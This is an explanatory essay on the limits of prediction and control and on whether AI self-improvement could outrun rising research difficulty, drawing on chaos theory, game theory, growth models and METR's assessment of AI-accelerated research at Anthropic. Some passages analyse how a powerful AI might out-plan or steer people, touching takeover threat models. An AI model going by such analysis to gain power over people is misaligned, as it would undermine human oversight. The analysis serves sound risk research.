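Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into irreducible error, which arises because families with identical records can have different outcomes, and learning error, which arises when the algorithm misestimates the true average outcome for each kind of record. Collecting more variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be about 10³⁸⁹⁶ possible records, but the teams had only 2,121 examples of grades to learn from. Even with 1,000 variables that interact only in pairs, an algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 numbers. This is the curse of dimensionality again, and nobody has found a short list of variables that avoids it for this problem.

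"Irreducible" here describes error that can't be removed with the data at hand, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for randomness in the events themselves, which no data could remove. The difference matters for AI because a system with access to people's messages or medical records would have information that surveys didn't collect. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models reading essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, and sometimes better. Richer data can therefore raise some limits on predictive accuracy, though it could hardly have predicted the death of Bella's father.

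### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Predicting human affairs differs from predicting the weather because people react to forecasts about themselves. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of traffic jams persuades enough drivers to stay at home.

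A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can sometimes allow for their reaction. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers that share by 0.3 points because some supporters don't bother to vote. A forecast of 55% would then produce a result of 53.5%. A forecast of 53.85% would be correct, because publishing it would lower the result by 1.15 points. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that such a forecast always exists if the result changes smoothly with the forecast.

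A forecast that stays correct when everyone believes it may not exist if people react abruptly. The economist Brian Arthur used the example of a bar that 100 people enjoy only when fewer than 60 of them go. If they all believe a forecast of 40 visitors, all 100 turn up, and if they all believe a forecast of 80, nobody does, so no forecast that they all believe can be right.

Keeping a forecast secret solves the problem only if the forecaster doesn't act on it. If an investor secretly expects a share to rise and buys a large amount, the purchase pushes up the price, and other traders notice. The larger the forecaster's actions, the more it has to predict how other people will respond to them. A very powerful AI would face this difficulty more than a less powerful one.

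### Strategic interaction

Forecasting is harder still when people try to anticipate one another. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who each choose repeatedly among 50 moves. They drew the payoffs for every pair of moves at random and then kept them fixed. Each player keeps a running score for every move. At each step the old scores fade slightly, each move's score rises or falls by what the move would have earned on average against the opponent's current habits, and the player shifts towards the highest-scoring moves. Experiments have found that people learn in roughly this way.

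Players of simple games such as noughts and crosses soon settle on a way of playing, but Alice and Bob often never did. As each adapted to the other, their habits changed chaotically, and a move could dominate for a while and then almost disappear. In the most complicated cases, the chaos had so many dimensions that it was practically indistinguishable from noise. Payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of large swings, much as financial markets do.

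Chaos was most common when the players had long memories and one player's gain was unrelated to the other's loss. Play usually settled down when memories were short and one player's gain was the other's loss. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

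Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable. Predicting play from similar moments in the past would require an impossible amount of data, as did forecasting the weather from similar past days. Neural networks could exploit regularities in the weather, but a random table of payoffs has none. Real markets and negotiations have rules, customs and common interests, so they may be easier to learn than games with random payoffs. The chaos in the simulations also depends partly on the learning rule.

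Economists often avoid modelling how people learn by assuming that play reaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing alone. In the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, each player chooses each option a third of the time. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, but his proof doesn't give a fast way to find it. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding one, even to within a very small error, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

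A typical PPAD problem involves a vast network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Someone at the start of a path knows that it must end, but may have to walk an exponential number of steps to get there. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for all such problems or proved that none exists. The class differs from NP-hardness because its problems always have an answer.

If even a computer cannot find the equilibrium of a large game, there is little reason to expect that people have reached it, so the equilibrium is a poor forecast of what they will do. However, the result concerns worst cases, and it does not apply when two players' interests are exactly opposed, because linear programming then finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. A player also does not need to find an equilibrium to win. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, although its designers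 had no guarantee that it would find one.

### Steering without foresight

People may be able to bring about an outcome even if they can't predict it. Charles, another child in the interviews by Lundberg and colleagues, got much worse grades than predicted because he spent a term of online school in the basement playing video games. No survey at age nine could have revealed that. But when his mother saw the grades, she told him "no more downstairs", and he went on to get As.

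This is feedback control, as with the thermostat in the first section, and it works even on chaotic systems. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for holding such a system steady. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating pattern, but it keeps passing close to patterns that it could repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. These patterns are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The controller waits until the system comes near a chosen pattern, then makes small corrections at every step to keep it there.

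Guinn's calculation from the previous section, which squares a number and subtracts 1.9, shows how little effort control can take. The simplest repeating pattern is the single number −0.9663, whose square minus 1.9 is −0.9663 again. Without control, any deviation from it nearly doubles at each step. Starting from 0.5, the sequence first comes within 0.07 of this number at step 16. A controller could then slightly adjust the amount subtracted, by 1.93 times the current deviation.

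| Step | Value | Amount subtracted next | Deviation after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.8997 | 1.771 | 0.004 |
| 17 | −0.9619 | 1.891 | 0.00002 |
| 18 | −0.9663 | 1.89996 | less than a billionth |

The controller predicts only one step ahead. Even if it can measure the number only to the nearest thousandth, it can keep the number within about 0.002 of the target for as long as it keeps correcting. A forecaster who measured the starting number ten million times more precisely would lose track of the uncontrolled sequence after about 49 steps. In the same year, William Ditto and two colleagues also used the method on a physical system, steadying a magnetic ribbon that was swaying chaotically.

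Sensitivity to small pushes can help a controller. In the 1980s NASA sent ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel to spare, to a comet by using small engine burns at points where they would greatly change its path. This worked because errors in predicted orbits grow slowly, so engineers could calculate what each burn would do.

The Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method can only hold a system in a pattern that the system would come near by itself. The wait for that may be long, and it grows with dimension. A system that wanders evenly over one dimension will be within a given 1% of its range about once in 100 steps. In ten dimensions, it will be within a given 1% of the range in all of them at once about once in 10²⁰ steps. A controller of something as complicated as an economy therefore cannot just wait for the right moment. It must intervene more strongly and in more ways, which depends on power and resources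 as much as on intelligence.

### Plans that need less prediction

Limits on prediction like the one in Heninger's pinball example matter to a plan only if its success depends on the outcome that can't be predicted. Skilled pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table, and planners can similarly prefer plans that work in most possible futures. A government that insures bank deposits does not have to predict which rumour will start a run, because depositors who know their money is safe have no reason to join one. A school can offer help to every pupil whose marks fall without predicting who they will be.

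A planner can hedge against the uncertainty that remains. If a project has a 20% chance of success, ten such independent projects have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. Hedging combines well with correction. For example, a publisher who cannot tell which message will spread can send out a hundred and promote the ones people start to share.

Hedging costs more, though, and it works only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason. If all ten projects depend on one permit with a 20% chance of approval, starting all ten is no better than starting one. These methods also require freedom to act. A prisoner with no more foresight than the guards has far fewer plans to choose from.

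### When small advantages add up

Better forecasts are often only slightly better, but small gains can have large effects in a repeated contest, contrary to what the earlier argument assumes. A player who has a 55% chance of winning each round, independently of the other rounds, wins a best-of-101 contest about 84% of the time.

| Chance of winning a round | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
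|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |

The pattern follows from how skill and luck accumulate. If a player's chance of winning a round is ½ + e, the expected lead after n rounds is 2en, while luck typically moves the lead by about √n. The ratio of the two is 2e√n, so if e is halved, the player needs four times as many rounds to be equally likely to win.

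Gains grow faster when the winner can reinvest them. Someone who repeatedly bets a tenth of their money at even money, with a 55% chance of winning, typically doubles it about every 140 bets. After 1,000 bets, they typically have about 150 times what they started with. If they bet 30% each time, they would gradually go broke, so the edge helps only when the bets are small enough.

Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind Preseen, an AI forecasting start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck and selection probably explain part of it. Another AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, had gained a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June. Growth like the developer's also slows as the stakes increase, because large bets move the price.

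In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra computation is less valuable over long periods, because chance events outweigh the benefits of thinking harder. They therefore doubted that an AI pursuing a long-term strategy would beat people who made the strategic decisions themselves and used AI for short-term tasks.

The formula 2e√n makes both claims precise. If a coin toss decides nine rounds out of ten and skill matters only in the tenth, the better player's chance of winning a round falls from 55% to 50.5%. The contest then needs about 10,000 rounds instead of 101 to give that player the same 84% chance of winning overall. A long horizon also limits the number of rounds. With one election every four years, 101 rounds take four centuries, while the same number of hour-long trades takes a little over four days.

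Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for rare decisions with noisy results, such as whether to sign a treaty. It is weaker when a long-term goal consists of many short tasks with visible results. A political party may pursue power for decades, but it also sends thousands of messages to voters and can learn from each. An AI could do such tasks better than people without predicting any further ahead. People with AI tools could narrow the AI's lead, as Barak and Edelman expect, if a person can approve decisions as fast as the contest requires. In chess, a person can't approve moves fast enough, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person adds almost nothing to the machine.

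### Where steering fails

**Delayed feedback.** A controller has to predict at least as far ahead as its information is late. In the squaring example, a measurement error of 0.001 grows to about 0.7 over ten steps, ten times as large as the deviation the controller corrected at step 16. If its measurements arrive ten steps late, it is correcting an error that no longer resembles the real one and may make things worse. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would allow only about ten more steps of delay. Central banks have a similar problem, because a change in interest rates can take more than a year to affect prices. Feedback control therefore still requires forecasts, but many short ones instead of one long one.

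**Unknown effects.** A controller also needs to know what its nudges do. In the squaring example, one multiplication shows this, but for a policy, somebody has to estimate what would happen with and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems from about a year ago were significantly worse at these conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts interviewed in November thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them. If an AI matches people at predicting elections, that is therefore weak evidence that it can change the results.

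Even a correct estimate may be of little use if people resist. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that existing tests only try to persuade people to do small things, such as agreeing with a claim or giving a £20 bonus to charity. Those tests are poor evidence either way about whether AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

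**Single attempts.** A 55% chance of winning each round becomes a reliable advantage only over many rounds. If failure is irreversible, the planner cannot correct it or make up for it later. Rehearsal can turn some single attempts into repeated ones, as when engineers test a rocket's engines separately before launch. A simulation can do the same, but only for problems its designers knew to include. People plotting to overthrow a government have few chances to rehearse realistically, because a failed rehearsal would alert the government.

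The squaring rule stays the same whatever the controller does, but people may learn to expect the nudges and work around them. A trading strategy that wins 55% of the time attracts imitators until the advantage disappears. The attacks on KataGo showed that a much weaker player can beat a superhuman one by searching for positions that the stronger player misjudges.

Against a single opponent with exactly opposite interests, a player can avoid this by playing an equilibrium strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who chooses at random will neither win nor lose on average, even against an opponent who can predict everything except the random choices. To win on average, the player has to exploit a pattern in the opponent's choices, which usually creates a pattern that the opponent can exploit. The advantage then goes to whoever adapts faster, so a machine that revises its strategy every minute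 could stay ahead of an organisation that meets once a month.

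## Whether self-improvement can outrun rising difficulty

In the earlier calculations, the solver's capability grew at a fixed rate, such as fourfold a year. If AI systems do AI research, the rate depends on how capable they already are. Each improvement speeds up the search for the next one, but the next one may be harder to find.

### Naam's model

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a simple calculation from Naam's 2014 posts in which rising difficulty outruns self-improvement. Suppose the work of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much work, but that is only enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The AI's successor is therefore only about 70% as intelligent as the AI.

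By the same reasoning, the team could only have designed something at its own level, so it could not have built the AI. Naam's second post avoids this problem by assuming that a designer of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. The table shows the results if every AI has the same time and computation and designs its successor from scratch.

| Work of designing a mind grows | 1st AI | 2nd AI | 3rd AI | 4th AI | Ceiling |
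|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in proportion to its intelligence | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| as the 1.1th power | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| as the square | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| exponentially | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The gains shrink toward zero in every row but the first, as Naam found. But the ceiling is low only if difficulty rises steeply, and reaching 2,048 times the original designers' intelligence would be an enormous change.

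Branwen objects that an AI would never have to settle for a successor 70% as intelligent, because it could easily copy itself. It could also improve its own design. If reaching intelligence A takes A² units of work in total, and an AI of intelligence A does A units of work a year, its intelligence rises by half a unit every year. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but intelligence still grows without limit.

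Naam also holds computation fixed, but Branwen objects that an AI that finds each doubling harder can use more computers. If the supply of computation grows fourfold a year, intelligence in this example eventually grows fourfold a year too, although difficulty still rises as the square. The growth comes from the extra computers, and self-improvement only lets intelligence grow as fast as the supply of computation.

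Self-improvement also doesn't have to continue forever to matter. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Branwen thinks each added neuron probably brought less than the last, but humans still took over the planet.

### Ideas get harder to find

Naam assumed that difficulty rises. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how fast it had risen in several fields. For computer chips, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

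The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which disputes the idea that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate. It responds in part to Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might get easier to improve as it advances. Bostrom reasoned that if steady effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months, each unit of effort must achieve more and more. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad replies that intelligence has not doubled nearly that fast, because exponentially better hardware has brought much slower gains in what computers can do. The number of chip researchers suggests that the effort was not steady either.

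Thorstad's first reply depends on the unit of measurement, since linear progress in chess ratings is exponential progress in the odds of winning. The evidence on chip research is firmer, but it does not show that self-improvement would slow down. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled 21.5 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, and each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and each doubling had let twice as many of them run, the number of researchers would have grown far faster than the number needed.

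Real chip-making also needs factories, which have become much more expensive, and extra transistors do not turn directly into extra researchers. Other fields have had much worse returns on research. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply that doubling productivity makes the next percentage gain about nine times as hard. So whether AI research can sustain itself depends heavily on whether it resembles chip design or the wider economy.

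### Jones's recipes

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones offers an explanation for steady growth. He treats an idea as a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients. As with the guest lists in the first section, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes, but very good ones may be exponentially rare.

Suppose half of all recipes have a quality of at least 1, a quarter have at least 2, an eighth at least 3, and so on. The expected number of recipes with a quality of at least q is then

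2ᴺ × 2^(−q)

The expected number of recipes with quality above q falls to one when q equals N, the number of ingredients, so the best recipe has a quality of about N. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and the best has a quality of around 20. With 40 ingredients there are about a trillion, and the best is around 40. The number of recipes grows exponentially with N, but the chance that a recipe exceeds quality q falls exponentially with q, so the best quality grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. If researchers add 2% more ingredients every year, the best recipe gets 2% better every year.

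The calculation assumes that researchers can identify the best recipe however many there are. If they have to test recipes one at a time, each extra unit of quality takes twice as many tests. Doubling the number of tests every year then adds only one unit of quality a year, which is linear growth. Exponential growth would need either a way to skip most of the bad recipes or good recipes to be less rare. If recipes twice as good were only ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in tests would double the quality.

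Now suppose AIs do the research, the number of AI researchers is proportional to the quality of the best recipe, and each finds new ingredients at a constant rate. The number of ingredients then grows at a rate proportional to itself, so progress is exponential. Progress is slower than exponential if ingredients get harder to find, and faster than exponential if each researcher finds them more quickly as the collection grows.

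### The standard model

Most recent models of self-improvement summarise all this in one equation. If A is the capability of AI, then

rate of growth of A = k × Aʳ

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and the percentage gain shrinks each year. If r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. The case of Naam's square law in which an AI builds on its own design has an r of 0.

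The table shows how long growth takes if A starts at 1 and at first rises at a rate of 1 a year.

| r | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 years | 999 years | 1 million years |
| 0.8 | 2.9 years | 15 years | 74 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |

With r at 1.2, A would become infinite after five years. Nobody seems to expect this to actually happen, since some limit would intervene first. *The AI explosion might never happen* uses "software singularity" for the case where each doubling is faster than the last, and "software fizzle" for the case where each is slower. It adds that a singularity would in practice turn into a fizzle once returns to research got worse.

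The exponent r can be broken down with a model that Jones published in 1995. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

rate of growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. When AIs do the research, and A measures how efficiently they use computation, a fixed stock of C computers provides labour of L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives r = 1 + λ − β. So progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the growing supply of labour then outweighs the growing difficulty.

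If λ is 1, the record of Moore's law implies a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 1.8. The figures for the American economy imply a β of about 3.1 and an r of about −1.1.

For AI software, researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which has the same threshold of 1. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a median of 1.2 for AI software in general, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either accelerate rapidly or fizzle out quickly.

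Better statistics may not soon reduce the uncertainty about software progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different assumptions could change some estimates of this progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that help mainly at large scale, rather than a steady stream of new algorithms. If a method shows its value only in large training runs, adding researchers without adding computers might not uncover many more like it.

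### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computation. If the supply of computers is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so r is 1.2. If research output depends equally on labour and on computation for experiments, doubling labour alone raises output by a factor of only √2. The effective λ halves, and r falls to 0.7. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before, but the scarcity of experiments turns explosive growth into growth that slows over time.

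In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computers, but if it is below 1, a fixed number of computers eventually limits progress, however much labour there is. Their first estimate was about 2.6, but it was about zero when they allowed for experiments near the frontier getting larger as models grow. The conclusion therefore depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

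There are arguments on both sides, and the data cannot settle them. More capable researchers might choose better experiments, learn more from each, or find ways to test ideas on small models. AI companies can also move computers from serving customers to research. But some methods fail only at large scale, and it may be impossible to identify them by reasoning alone.

People can also be a bottleneck, though many models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI does all the research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* takes up the economist Tom Cunningham's point that AI agents may do research on their own and still have diminishing returns. A company would then use agents first and turn to humans for what remained. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and humans did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast.

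### The time each cycle takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, so A can speed up its own growth immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI before it can help build the next. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also proposed the constant-failure model, examines this delay in Forethought's August 2026 paper on intelligence explosions. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

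If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each makes a finite improvement, so A cannot become infinite by a particular date, even if r is far above 1. A can still grow faster than any exponential, for example if each generation adds the square of its capability and all generations take equally long.

Ord illustrates the alternative with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. But if no cycle can take less than a month, the acceleration stops after five doublings, a little before the four-year mark. From then on, speed doubles every month, an increase of about 4,000-fold a year.

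How quickly the cycles shorten matters more than how much each one achieves. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit. About 12,000 cycles fit into the first 10 years and about 270 million into the first 20. Because any finite period contains only finitely many cycles, capability would stay finite even if each cycle multiplied it by an enormous factor. But if the nth cycle took slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many cycles would fit into about 100 years. Capability would then become infinite even if the nth cycle added only 1/n to it.

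Ord thinks it very unlikely that self-improvement cycles could be shortened without limit. Some take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that feeds it instructions, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced slower human work, settle into a fast exponential once the cycles reached their minimum length, and eventually level off. A minimum cycle length would therefore rule out a literal singularity but not a dangerous speed-up, since even making research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

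### Why measurements cannot settle it

If an AI company measured its growth and found that r was above 1, that would be evidence for an explosion, but Ord shows that it could not be proof. When capability A grows at a rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of dA/f(A) from the present level upwards. Whether that integral is finite depends on how f behaves at levels nobody has reached, where returns could be much better or worse than they are today.

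An accelerating growth rate is also not a reliable sign that capability will reach infinity in a finite time. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite. The exponents in the table are also hard to tell apart early on. The first tenfold gain takes 2.9 years with r at 0.8 and 1.8 years with r at 1.2, and a modest change in k could hide the difference. A millionfold gain takes about 16 times as long at 0.8 as at 1.2.

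Ord also points out that the usual equation describes efficiency, not intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might fail to train an AI well on tasks where no program can grade the answer. Efficiency could therefore explode while some abilities hardly improved.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

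On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

METR had expected diminishing returns and the reliance on ever more computation to hold progress back, so it thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times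 as fast as before.

Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One may be the shift to models that reason at length before answering. On the three measures where Epoch AI found an acceleration, capabilities fitted two straight lines, and the line for these models was two to three times as steep as the line for models that answer directly. Such a shift can speed up progress even if AI isn't speeding up research.

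The doubling is strong evidence that rising difficulty had not already cancelled out AI's contribution. But it isn't enough to estimate r, because that also requires knowing how much extra research effort produced the extra speed, and nobody has a good measure of that effort. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. If the pace doubled, λ would be about 0.28 if effective research effort had risen 12-fold, and about 1 if it had only doubled. Both figures are somewhat too low if ideas also got harder to find during the year.

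Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, a company's progress may also depend on how many experiments it can run.

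METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders cannot check the finding well because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's staff also disagreed about the results. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

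Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors, less than a year away. The essay also quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. These extrapolations are about how much of the work AI will do, not how much progress each unit of that work will bring. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was still mainly assisting people.

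A single doubling of the pace is compatible with every value of r in the table. Anthropic would have seen the same results that year if AI had doubled the speed of research once and then stopped getting better at it. Later doublings would be more informative, especially if METR could also track research effort, the computation used for experiments and the time between generations of models. If the pace doubled again with a smaller increase in computation and human labour than the first time, that would be evidence that AI's contribution was growing faster than the difficulty. If each doubling instead took several times as many experiments as the last, the supply of computers would limit the pace.
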